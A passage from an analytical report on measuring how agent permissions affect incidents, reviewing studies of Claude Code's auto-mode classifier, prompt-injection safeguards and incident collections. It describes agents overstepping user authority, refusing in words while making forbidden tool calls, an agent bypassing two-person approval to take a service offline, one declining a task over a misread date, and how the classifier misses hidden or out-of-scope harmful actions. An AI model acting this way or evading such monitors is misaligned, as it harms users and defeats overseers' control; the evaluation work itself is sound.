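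Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, ran a larger experiment with six models and simulated tools for regulated work, such as handling patient records. They combined three versions of the agent's standing instructions with three levels of enforcement (no monitoring, silent logging, and blocking). Most of the 17,420 runs involved a request for forbidden data. Even when the instructions stressed safety, there were 219 runs in which the model refused in words but made the forbidden tool call.

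GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16% of runs when its instructions encouraged tool use and in 73% when they stressed safety. A company that rewrites its agent's instructions when it grants a permission could therefore mistake the effect of the new instructions for that of the permission.

Blocking forbidden calls did not detectably change how often the models attempted them. The largest change for any model was 4.5 percentage points, but with about 252 runs in each group, the experiment had 80% power only for differences of 10 to 13 points. Those figures are optimistic because each group ran the same 84 set-ups three times. If the three runs of a set-up always gave the same result, the smallest detectable difference would be about 20 points. In the running example, an increase from one incident in 1,000 runs to two is a difference of 0.1 points, far smaller than this experiment could reliably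 detect.

This design was very unlikely to detect a deterrent effect, because a run counted as unsafe from its first forbidden call, and the model usually had no information about the blocking until the software refused that call. A better test would count further attempts after the first refusal, or tell the model about the blocking in advance. Blocking did reduce the share of runs in which private data appeared in the model's answer, by 6 to 31 percentage points depending on the model.

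The experiment also shows why a comparison of permissions should report how often the agent acted in each arm, since an agent that does less will usually look safer. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other five models, but it made no tool calls at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11–24%.

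### What all eight combinations reveal

Unlike these two experiments, a factorial study by Zhang and colleagues varied several tools separately. They had GPT-5.2 translate 400 theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with every combination of three tools: feedback from the program that checks Lean code, a search for existing definitions, and drafts from a specialised model. The prompts differed between arms only in their description of the available tools.

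Without tools, 19.75% of the translations were faithful. Feedback alone added 41.5 percentage points, search alone 13.25 and drafts alone 4.75. An agent with all three tools translated 60.5% of the theorems faithfully, compared with the roughly 79% expected if these gains added up. Feedback and search overlap, because an error message often contains information the agent would otherwise have searched for. Search added 12.4 points without feedback but only 1.2 with it.

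Permissions can overlap in the same way, as an unrestricted shell and a web tool do. Testing such permissions one at a time would overstate the risk of granting both. In the eight-cell example, one-at-a-time tests would instead understate the risk of granting network access and credentials together.

Drafts seemed to help by 3.9 points without feedback but to hurt by 2.0 points with it. This reversal is less certain than the overlap between feedback and search, because the interaction between drafts and feedback is only about 1.9 standard errors from zero.

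Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, applied the same design to three safeguards:

- **Tracing** blocks a risky action if untrusted or secret material may have influenced it.
- **The authority check** compares an action's effects with what the user asked for.
- **Adaptation** adjusts how the system handles an action just before it runs, mainly to avoid needless refusals.

They tested all eight combinations on the same 1,167 cases with one model, Qwen-3.8-27B, for a total of 9,336 scored outcomes. The cases came from several published sets of agent tests. Results for two of them, AgentDojo and MCPTox, show how much the safeguards depend on each other:

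| Safeguards switched on | Successful attacks (AgentDojo) | Tasks completed (AgentDojo) | Requests refused (MCPTox) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 42.2% |
| Tracing | 0% | 13.6% | 78.4% |
| Authority check | 0% | 64.6% | 99.3% |
| Adaptation | 33.3% | 76.8% | 0.8% |
| Tracing and authority check | 0% | 65.2% | 98.5% |
| Tracing and adaptation | 0% | 13.6% | 46.5% |
| Authority check and adaptation | 0% | 66.2% | 1.6% |
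| All three | 0% | 67.2% | 2.3% |

Tracing lowers the share of completed tasks by 63 points without the authority check but has no effect with it, because the authority check restores legitimate actions that tracing has blocked. The average loss is 31 points, but no agent in the experiment would see a loss of that size. A company that tested tracing alone would have rejected it. It would probably have rejected the authority check too, since on its own the check makes the agent refuse almost every MCPTox request. With adaptation on, the authority check raises refusals only from 0.8% to 1.6%.

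The experiment reveals less about security. Six of the eight combinations stopped every AgentDojo attack, so these cases can't show whether tracing adds any protection to the authority check. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the full combination has no demonstrated security benefit of its own. Finding one would take harder cases. The safeguards did perform differently on another test set, PASB, where 31% of attacks succeeded with tracing alone and none succeeded with the authority check alone. But the researchers always switched the authority check's several components on or off together, so even this factorial design can't identify which of them stopped the attacks.

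### Protections removed together or tested apart

Yu (2026), in *Metis*, describes a program that controls an agent's actions. If the agent passes part of its work to a second agent, a gate approves or refuses each of the second agent's actions, and a filter hides certain tools from it. With both on, the program blocked an unauthorised action and hid all five tools that the second agent should not have. With both off, the action went through and all five tools were visible.

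This comparison changed the gate and the filter together, so it has the same defect as a bundle of grants. The filter presumably hid the tools, but either protection might have stopped the action, and Yu says their individual effects are unidentified. Each condition had one case, which gave the same result every time, so two more runs, one with only the gate and one with only the filter, would have completed the factorial design.

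Testing safeguards separately can also fail to show which works best. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, tested four safeguards on an agent based on GPT-5.1, each in its own scenario, with ten runs before adding it and ten after. Removing secrets from the agent's environment reduced unsafe runs from ten to zero, while filtering hostile text reduced them from nine to five. These results don't establish that removing secrets is the better safeguard, because the two were tested against different dangers.

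Ten runs are also very few. Unsafe runs fell from four in ten to none when the agent could use only an approved list of tools, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about 9% of the time. Goel presents the experiment as an illustration, not an estimate of how common these failures are.

Experiments can also vary how an agent uses a permission rather than whether it has it. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) had an agent reconfigure a simulated computer network through either an unrestricted shell or structured requests that software checks and can undo. The researchers introduced the same six sets of faults in both arms. The agent failed all six times with the shell and succeeded all six times with structured requests. If the interface made no difference, a result this one-sided would have about a 3% chance of occurring.

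The agent damaged no other customer's service in either arm, which Bracciale and colleagues attribute to the isolation between customers on the network. But six runs without such damage are compatible with a damage rate as high as 39%, so the experiment supports a claim about reliability but not about safety. A company considering permission A could add a similar arm, in which the agent gets a small set of structured commands instead of a full shell.

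### A 19.2% rate with permissions held constant

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina report that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The user's instruction set the limits, and the researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible in every run. For example, an agent asked to suggest which emails to delete could also delete them. Because the study did not vary permissions, the 19.2% figure does not measure the effect of granting too many.

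They did vary the model, how much it reasoned, and the harness, the program that connects the model to its tools. Four models, two levels of reasoning, and three harnesses made 24 combinations, and each attempted 286 tasks, for 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations. Overall, it was almost the same at the low reasoning setting (19.3%) as at the high one (19.1%).

The researchers also compared matched versions of some tasks. In 87 pairs, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary work pressures and in 17.6% of runs when someone had planted a hostile instruction. Tests that contain only attacks would therefore miss many of the failures that occur under ordinary pressures.

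In the result closest to a permission experiment, agents that consulted the user before finishing a task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. However, the agents decided when to ask, so they may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to notice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning and subject area, but those adjustments can't remove every such difference. Randomly requiring approval in half of the runs would settle whether consulting the user reduces overstepping, and would make the study a test of permissions.

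### Shared seeds and repeated scenarios

A laboratory study can contain much less evidence than its number of runs implies. Zhang and colleagues built their 286 tasks from 44 real cases and ran each task 24 times. If all 6,864 runs were independent, the margin of error around 19.2% would be about 0.9 percentage points. It would be about 4.6 points if all runs of the same task had the same outcome, and about 12 if all tasks built from the same case did too. The true margin is somewhere between 0.9 and 12 points. In their analysis of consultation, the researchers account for the similarity between runs of the same task.

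A less obvious kind of dependence comes from random seeds, the starting numbers from which a program derives choices that look random. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) ran seven open models on 400 cases from Agent Security Bench, a set of tests in which an agent may be tricked into using an attacker's tool. Rerunning a model with the same seed on the same server reproduced every result, so the repeat added no evidence. Changing only the seed altered up to 17% of a model's results.

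The seed affected the results by setting the order in which the agent saw its tools, since some models tend to choose whichever tool comes first. Many of the changes in individual cases cancelled out, so a model's overall rate of successful attacks moved by at most 5 percentage points. But one seed set the order for all 400 cases, so it could push many results in the same direction. The variance of the overall rate was 1.7 times what independent cases would produce, so the 400 cases provided about as much information as 235 independent ones. When the researchers shuffled the tools separately for each case, the variance fell to 0.9 times the value expected for independent cases.

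When both arms share the same shuffles, each case has the same tool order in both, so the effect of the order largely cancels out. Bounite and Iklassov used this method to test a defence that repeats the user's task after every tool result. Single-seed comparisons had put its effect on one model at either 4.5 or 1.8 points. With eight new sets of shuffles, each used in both arms, the attack rate was lower with the defence every time, by 4.8 points on average.

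An experiment on permissions needs this precaution even more than a test of a defence does, because granting a permission often adds a tool to the agent's list. If the harness then reorders the other tools, the two arms differ in more than the permission. The company can shuffle the list separately for each task, keep the shared tools in the same order in both arms, and insert the new tool at a random position.

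Runs with the same seed can still differ when the model's own output varies. Bounite and Iklassov found that an identical rerun through commercial services changed 13.8% of the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. Companies using such services need to run each task several times in each arm, and should count each task, rather than each run, as an independent observation.

### What transfers to real use

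Suppose the company won't give agents serving real users both open network access (B) and production credentials (C). It tests all four combinations of B and C in a sandbox, on tasks it chose because they often go wrong. It finds 200 incidents per 10,000 runs with neither permission, with B alone and with C alone, and 1,000 with both. In production, the three safer combinations each have 10 incidents per 10,000 runs. What rate should the company expect in production with both permissions?

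| What the company assumes will transfer | Predicted incidents per 10,000 real runs with B and C |
|---|---|
| The ratio (five times the rate of the safer combinations) | 50 |
| The difference (800 more than the safer combinations) | 810 |

The ratio is the better guess if the sandbox contains 20 times as many risky tasks as real work, because that raises all four rates by the same factor. The ratio could still be badly wrong if permissions B and C are most dangerous together in a kind of task the company left out of the sandbox. The finding that the two permissions interact is more likely to hold in real work than either number.

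Laboratory incident rates depend heavily on which tasks the researchers choose. Yu and colleagues designed their requests as stress tests and say that the violation rates are higher than in routine use. Llama's rate ranged from 12% to 85% depending on the type of request, so a different mix of requests could have produced almost any average in between. Llama was more dangerous than Mistral for plain requests but less dangerous for urgent ones. Zhang and colleagues started from cases in which agents had already overstepped, so their 19.2% is a poor estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

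The size of an effect can also depend on the task. In the Lean experiment, feedback added 53 points in complex analysis but only about 20 in algebra. A company should check whether a permission has a similar effect across several kinds of task before applying a laboratory estimate to its own work.

Some laboratory results make an idle or broken agent look safe. Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence that warned agents about attacks. On one model, the agent used no tools in 69% of the attacks the defence stopped. In another case, the server rejected all 400 requests, and the benchmark recorded no successful attacks. A sandbox trial of B and C should record failed runs separately and check that the agent still completes its tasks.

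Agents may also recognise the test, as they might with planted cases. If recognition makes an agent more careful by the same factor in every arm, the ratios between arms may still be accurate. But only agents with C open the fake passwords, and they may notice that the passwords are fake and behave unusually well. The sandbox would then understate the danger of the one combination the company built it to study. To check for this, the company can have a separate model guess which runs are tests, and compare its guesses across the four combinations. If the model identifies runs with C as tests much more often, the company needs more convincing credentials before it can trust a clean result.

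## A permission change tested and rolled out: Claude Code's auto mode

Between March and October 2026, Anthropic moved much of the work of approving actions in Claude Code from users to auto mode's classifier. The classifier covers shell commands, network connections and outside tools, so turning on auto mode widens several permissions at once in real projects.

### From approval prompts to a classifier

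When Anthropic described auto mode in March, users were accepting 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them. Users did reject 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but people may reject a plan because it is a poor idea rather than a dangerous one.

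Many users had also changed their settings to see fewer prompts. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode on March 24 as a preview for the Team plan. Anthropic added the Pro plan in May and made the mode available to all users on July 10. On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Hall reported the change that day in *PSA* (2026). Users who had chosen another default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch.

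Enterprise and cloud customers followed within weeks. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the default for interactive sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) was describing that default by September 28. Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules still start in manual mode, as do automated runs with no user present. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week.

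File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without the classifier's review. For most other actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. When it blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

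### One planted command for each of 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

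The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked six, from which the rest of the table follows:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

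Both reviewers judged the same commands, so neither had an easier set. McNemar's test sets aside the 247 commands on which they agreed and uses the other 806. If the two were equally good, each would have blocked about 403 commands that the other allowed, give or take about 28. The actual split was 800 to 6 in auto mode's favour. Even ten disagreements, all in its favour, would have been strong evidence, because equally good reviewers would produce a result that one-sided only about once in 500 trials.

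Pairing also gives a result for both reviewers from each session, so the study needed half as many sessions as one with separate groups. It did little to reduce the chance error for a given number of results, because the two reviewers' mistakes were only weakly related. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed. Auto mode's overall block rate was 75.4 percentage points higher than the testers', with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, compared with 2.8 for separate groups of the same size.

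If every command had needed approval from both a human reviewer and auto mode, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. Anthropic doesn't make this comparison, but it follows from the table. Human reviewers this inattentive add little to the classifier. They also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

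The testers had no stake in the project and could not lose their own files, which may have made them careless, though knowing that someone was watching may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so it is impossible to tell a careless tester from a command that was hard to recognise. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only 50, and auto mode always gave the same verdict on each, the margin of error around its 89% would be about 9 percentage points instead of 2, but the gap between the reviewers would still be very large.

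The published results also leave out how often each reviewer blocked harmless commands, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. In March, Anthropic found in a separate test that auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work.

Most importantly, the trial measured how well dangerous commands were caught, not how often incidents occurred. The incident rate also depends on how often the agent proposes something harmful, and the permission mode could change that. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, so an agent in auto mode would have to propose about eight times as many harmful actions to cause as many incidents. That seems unlikely for the same piece of work, but users may give the agent longer tasks. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times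 longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Each run could therefore have more incidents even if each action is less likely to cause one.

### How often the classifier misses harmful actions

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often harder to recognise. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested auto mode on software operations tasks with deliberately vague instructions. Their results are far worse than Anthropic's:

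| Actions tested | Share that auto mode allowed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the classifier | 7% |
| 1,053 commands planted in front of testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had asked for | 17% |
| 24 actions outside the intended scope of vague requests (Yang and colleagues) | 54% |
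| Out-of-scope actions on similar requests (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |

The table shows that auto mode has no single miss rate that a company could apply to its own work. It doesn't show a trend, because the classifier changed between these tests.

Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number" because those actions came from real sessions. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52, with an exact binomial 95% confidence interval of 8.2% to 30.3%. The interval accounts only for chance. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it omits harmful actions that nobody noticed, as any approval log would. Anthropic also tuned part of the classifier on these cases, which may have made the result look better than it would on new ones.

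In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Yang and colleagues studied the same problem from the user's side. In one of their tasks, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it may delete only the user's own. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). These rates are too close to show that it could tell the two apart.

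The classifier's verdicts were also unstable. It originally missed 13 of the 24 actions, but when the researchers submitted the same actions again, it missed ten in one comparison and 16 in another. Adding the missing limits to the user's request cut the misses from 16 to two and false blocks from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

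This criticism also applies to the trial with paid testers. Someone working on their own project may know which files belong to a colleague even if they never told the agent. A human approver has the greatest advantage over a classifier in such cases, and a trial that uses clearly dangerous commands leaves them out.

A command can also look harmless when the danger is in the program it starts. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, gives the example of instructions that tell an agent to fetch model files with a package that secretly sends out data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this attack. He accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but asks for more independent confirmation.

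*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar by hiding harmful behaviour inside a tool that the user asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks with auto mode and 71.6% without approvals. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of auto mode, because the agent ran inside Claude Code only when auto mode was on. The researchers also used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the figures may not apply to Anthropic's own classifier.

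A cleaner comparison in the same study changed only the approver inside Claude Code. The replacement ran each command in an isolated container and inspected the effects before deciding whether to keep them. It reduced the harm rate on the hidden-harm tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. A company worried about permission A could do the same, although this method can't undo effects that leave the container.

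Anthropic's strongest-looking result on prompt injection is weak evidence that auto mode itself prevents attacks. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with all permission checks bypassed, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. The models were already resisting almost all of these attacks without the classifier, and the difference between two successes and none is too small to credit to it.

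### Flagged sessions and pull requests

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. The model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 or more meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm that severe, which the user hadn't explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Manual sessions also had the higher share at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

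This comes closer to an incident rate than the tester trial does, but nobody assigned the sessions to a mode at random. Auto mode was optional at the time, and users had reasons to choose different modes for different work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Another, at the self-driving company Nuro, leaves it when the work affects other teams. If many users do the same, the manual group contains more of the tasks that could cause serious harm, and the 6.3% partly reflects users' sensible caution.

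The flag creates another problem. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flags in each mode. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions and serious harm occurs in 63 of them, so that the modes are equally safe. If the system flags all 63 harmful sessions in each mode, but a total of 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the results are:

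| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harm as a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Harm as a share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.063% |

The system might flag more sessions in auto mode if, for example, blocked attempts triggered flags. It could also flag fewer, and then the published comparison would understate auto mode's advantage. Anthropic reports neither the total number of sessions in each mode nor the number flagged, so readers can't calculate a rate per session or a margin of error. Counts of actions would also help, because a seven-hour session has more opportunities for harm than a ten-minute one.

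The claim about productivity has the same weaknesses. Among Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. But developers who already produce more code see more prompts and have more reason to turn them off, so their high output may be a cause of their using auto mode as well as a result. The comparison also leaves out customers that tried auto mode and gave it up, or never wanted it. Without data on hours worked or the size of the changes, the 25% difference could reflect faster work, longer hours or smaller pull requests.

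### What the rollout could attribute

Anthropic staggered the August rollout by subscription plan and reports no randomly chosen control group. For several weeks, new sessions started in auto mode on Team plans but not on Enterprise plans. Anthropic could compare how the rate of harm changed on the two plans over that period, but it would have to assume that the rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. Large companies with their own security staff may not follow the same trend as small teams.

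Even a sound comparison between plans would measure the combined effect of several changes. On August 7, a week before the new default, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the classifier, which made auto mode cheaper for those who already used it. Auto mode also suspends a user's broad allow rules, because a rule allowing Python commands, for example, would let them bypass the classifier. The new default therefore changed the set of commands that were reviewed as well as the reviewer.

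For users who had approved each command by hand, auto mode was a grant, since the agent could now act without asking. For users whose rules had let nearly everything through, it was closer to a withdrawal of permissions. Suppose half of all runs belong to each group, and the incident rates change as follows:

| | Incidents per 10,000 runs before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users who approved commands by hand | 10 | 15 |
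| Users with broad allow rules | 30 | 15 |
| Average | 20 | 15 |

The average falls by a quarter, so the rollout looks like a success even though it made the careful users less safe. In this example, Anthropic could have gotten most of the benefit by suspending the broad rules and changing nothing for the other users.

The agent and the classifier kept changing as well. The classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. In early November, Anthropic changed what happens in some sessions when its servers can't check an action, and three days later it released a new default model in its Fable series. Without a group that receives the same updates but keeps manual approval, it is hard to tell whether auto mode caused a change in incidents after the rollout.

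Cursor, another coding tool, rolled out a similar classifier differently, making it the default for new users only, according to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. That spares existing users a sudden change, but any difference between the two groups could come from their experience with the tool rather than from the classifier.

### A randomised version of the rollout

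Anthropic could have waived the classifier's cost for everyone first, as it nearly did, and then randomly assigned accounts to four groups:

| Group | Default reviewer | Broad allow rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (old default) | User | In force |
| 2 | User | Suspended |
| 3 | Classifier | In force |
| 4 (August default) | Classifier | Suspended |

The difference between groups 1 and 2 is the effect of suspending the rules. Groups 2 and 4 face the same commands with different reviewers, so the difference between them is the effect of replacing the user with the classifier. Group 3 completes the factorial design and would show whether the classifier helps less when broad rules let commands bypass it. Anthropic could also have measured the effect of price by keeping the charge for a random share of groups 3 and 4.

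The groups could start small, as in a canary release. Individual subscribers can be assigned one by one, but everyone in a Team customer's organization should be in the same group, because colleagues share code. Every group should receive new models on the same day. Users must remain free to change modes, so analysts should compare the groups as originally assigned. This comparison measures the effect of the default mode, which is what Anthropic was deciding. Graders should also examine sessions selected whether or not they were flagged, without knowing which mode was used.

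A company of Anthropic's size could probably run this experiment. Suppose serious unrequested harm occurs in one manual session out of 10,000, and the classifier reduces it by the same proportion as in the flagged sessions, where the figure fell from 6.3 to 2.4. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 283,000 sessions per group, and somewhat more because sessions from the same account resemble each other. An automated grader would have to check them all. For rarer harm, Anthropic could start from harmful proposals instead of incidents.

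### Anthropic's case for acting on what it had

Anthropic argues that auto mode replaces permission prompts as people actually use them, with far less than careful review. Auto mode's classifier did much better than the testers, and the share of users with their own allow rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Waiting for a study of incidents would have left those users with little protection. Anthropic had also offered auto mode as an option for nearly five months, made it the default for its own staff, and paid outside firms to attack it. Users could still return to manual approval with a keystroke.

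I think this was enough to justify offering auto mode widely, and probably enough for the new default. The tester trial leaves little doubt that the classifier catches obvious dangers that tired reviewers miss. The case is weaker for people who do read their prompts. In March, Anthropic said that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for them, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The new default will apply to some people who read their prompts, including any who don't notice the change.

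The need to act quickly also doesn't explain the missing control group. Anthropic was already withholding the default from Enterprise customers for several weeks. Withholding it from a random 5% of Pro, Max and Team accounts over the same period would have delayed the change for few users and allowed a direct comparison of harm between accounts with and without it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells access to its models and agents that wait less for approval can do more work. It promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave its Opus 5 model running for hours on large tasks, and it published customers' success stories on the day it announced the default. Giving up the classifier charge went against that interest, at least in the short term. Anthropic also designed or commissioned the favourable safety tests and decided what to publish. That is a good reason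 to ask for the missing session counts, though it can't plausibly account for a result of 800 to 6.

The October extension to other Claude apps rests on less evidence. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but that the published data cover only Claude Code. Someone who uses an agent to manage email or documents faces different dangers from a programmer, and may have no version history to use to undo a mistake.

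## What usage data and incident records can and cannot attribute

Most companies will never run a controlled trial of their agent's permissions. They will want to use their usage logs and incident reports to find out whether more autonomy leads to more incidents. But usage studies count runs without recording which ones ended in harm, and incident collections leave out how many runs went well.

### Users who grant more autonomy are different users

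Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.

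The first and last points on the curve describe different groups of users, so the curve can rise even if nobody comes to trust the agent more, though some people probably do. The data cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always approve everything automatically and 800 never do, and that 100 of the first group and 150 of the second reach 750 sessions. The share who approve everything automatically rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed a setting.

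The rise in interruptions is also hard to interpret because turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. If a typical turn doubled in length and users became 10% less likely to interrupt any given action, the share of turns interrupted would still rise from 5% to about 9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* links the longer turns to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product. Each of these could also change the incident rate.

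Even if Anthropic had counted incidents in these sessions, simply comparing sessions with and without automatic approval would mislead. Suppose automatic approval doubles everyone's incident rate, from 20 to 40 per 10,000 sessions for new users and from 5 to 10 for experienced users, who write clearer instructions. If both groups complete the same number of sessions, and new users approve automatically in 20% of theirs and experienced users in 40%, the overall rate is 20 with automatic approval and about 14 without it. The comparison would show an increase of less than 50%, even though the rate doubled in each group.

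Comparing users with the same experience would remove that error, but not the one that affects the flagged auto mode sessions, where people choose the setting to suit the task. An analyst could follow the same people before and after they stop approving actions, but that takes many sessions per person. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, or 1.7 each on average. The before-and-after comparison could also mislead, because people may change the setting on the day they start a different kind of work.

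In February, manual approval was still the default, and Anthropic noted that part of the trend may reflect users adjusting the product to their preferences. Auto mode has since become the default, so a similar curve would now partly measure which users had switched it off.

The study also examined 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions an agent takes through its tools, and found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. This figure is a useful measure of exposure to harm, but it does not show how many of those actions did harm.

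### 695 incidents and no rate

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, started with 3,754 records from two public repositories and kept 695 incidents in which a deployed agent failed someone who used or encountered it. They classed 453 as low autonomy, where a person was involved each time the agent contributed, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or observed. Two coders agreed almost perfectly on this classification.

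The counts can't show which level is more dangerous without data on how much use occurs at each level. If a tenth of all agent use is highly autonomous, the incident rate there is nearly five times the rate at low autonomy, but if half of all use is highly autonomous, it is about half the low-autonomy rate. Wang and colleagues say their counts describe the reported record, and they draw no conclusions from the differences.

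Shares of incidents have the same limitation. The agent went beyond what the user had delegated in 38% of the incidents at each autonomy level. The shares would also be equal if autonomy tripled every kind of failure, so they don't show that autonomy has no effect on this kind.

Like Feng and colleagues' five levels, these two are too broad for decisions about permissions. The company in the running example could grant A, B and C without moving from one to the other. Wang and colleagues considered a finer classification, but incident reports rarely record approval requirements or what actions the agent could take consistently enough to support one.

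Many incidents are also missing. When the researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over, 23 belonged in the collection, which implies about 230 among all 2,775. The repositories have gaps too. One has 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other has 16, but only six appear in both. If the two collect incidents independently, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations puts the total at 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53, of which the repositories together hold 30. The real total is probably higher, because widely reported incidents tend to reach both.

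The collection is better at showing how harm happens. In one case, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. However rare such cases are, a company considering permission C can learn from this one that an agent should have its own credentials.

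### 118 failures in one repository

A single user can keep a much more complete record. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) logged 118 failures by three agent tools editing one personal repository, almost all of them over six weeks. The largest group, 48 failures, was out-of-date documentation. Only six were destructive or risky actions.

Thirty-five of the 48 documentation failures were found on one day, when two agents audited the whole repository. Without that day, documentation failures drop from 41% of all failures to 16%. Similarly, a company that grants B and starts searching its logs more thoroughly in the same week would find more incidents even if B had no effect. The ledger also omits small mistakes that the user corrected in conversation, and it has no count of runs. The repository's 912 commits (saved sets of changes) in the six weeks can't substitute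 for that count, because one run can produce several commits or none, and a background program made many of them automatically.

The ledger contains no comparison of one set of permissions with another. But Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested whether five past fixes still mattered, by restoring the repository to its state just before each fix and repeating the original task with and without it. In one case, the agent left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without an automatic check and in neither of the two completed runs with it. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

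Three other failures didn't recur in any run, with or without their fixes. Three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, so this is weak evidence that a fix has become unnecessary. The fifth test produced no result because the agent read the real date from the computer's clock, concluded that old deadlines were close, and declined the task. The whole set of 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so a company could afford to repeat each case a hundred times.

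### An internet connection nobody meant to grant

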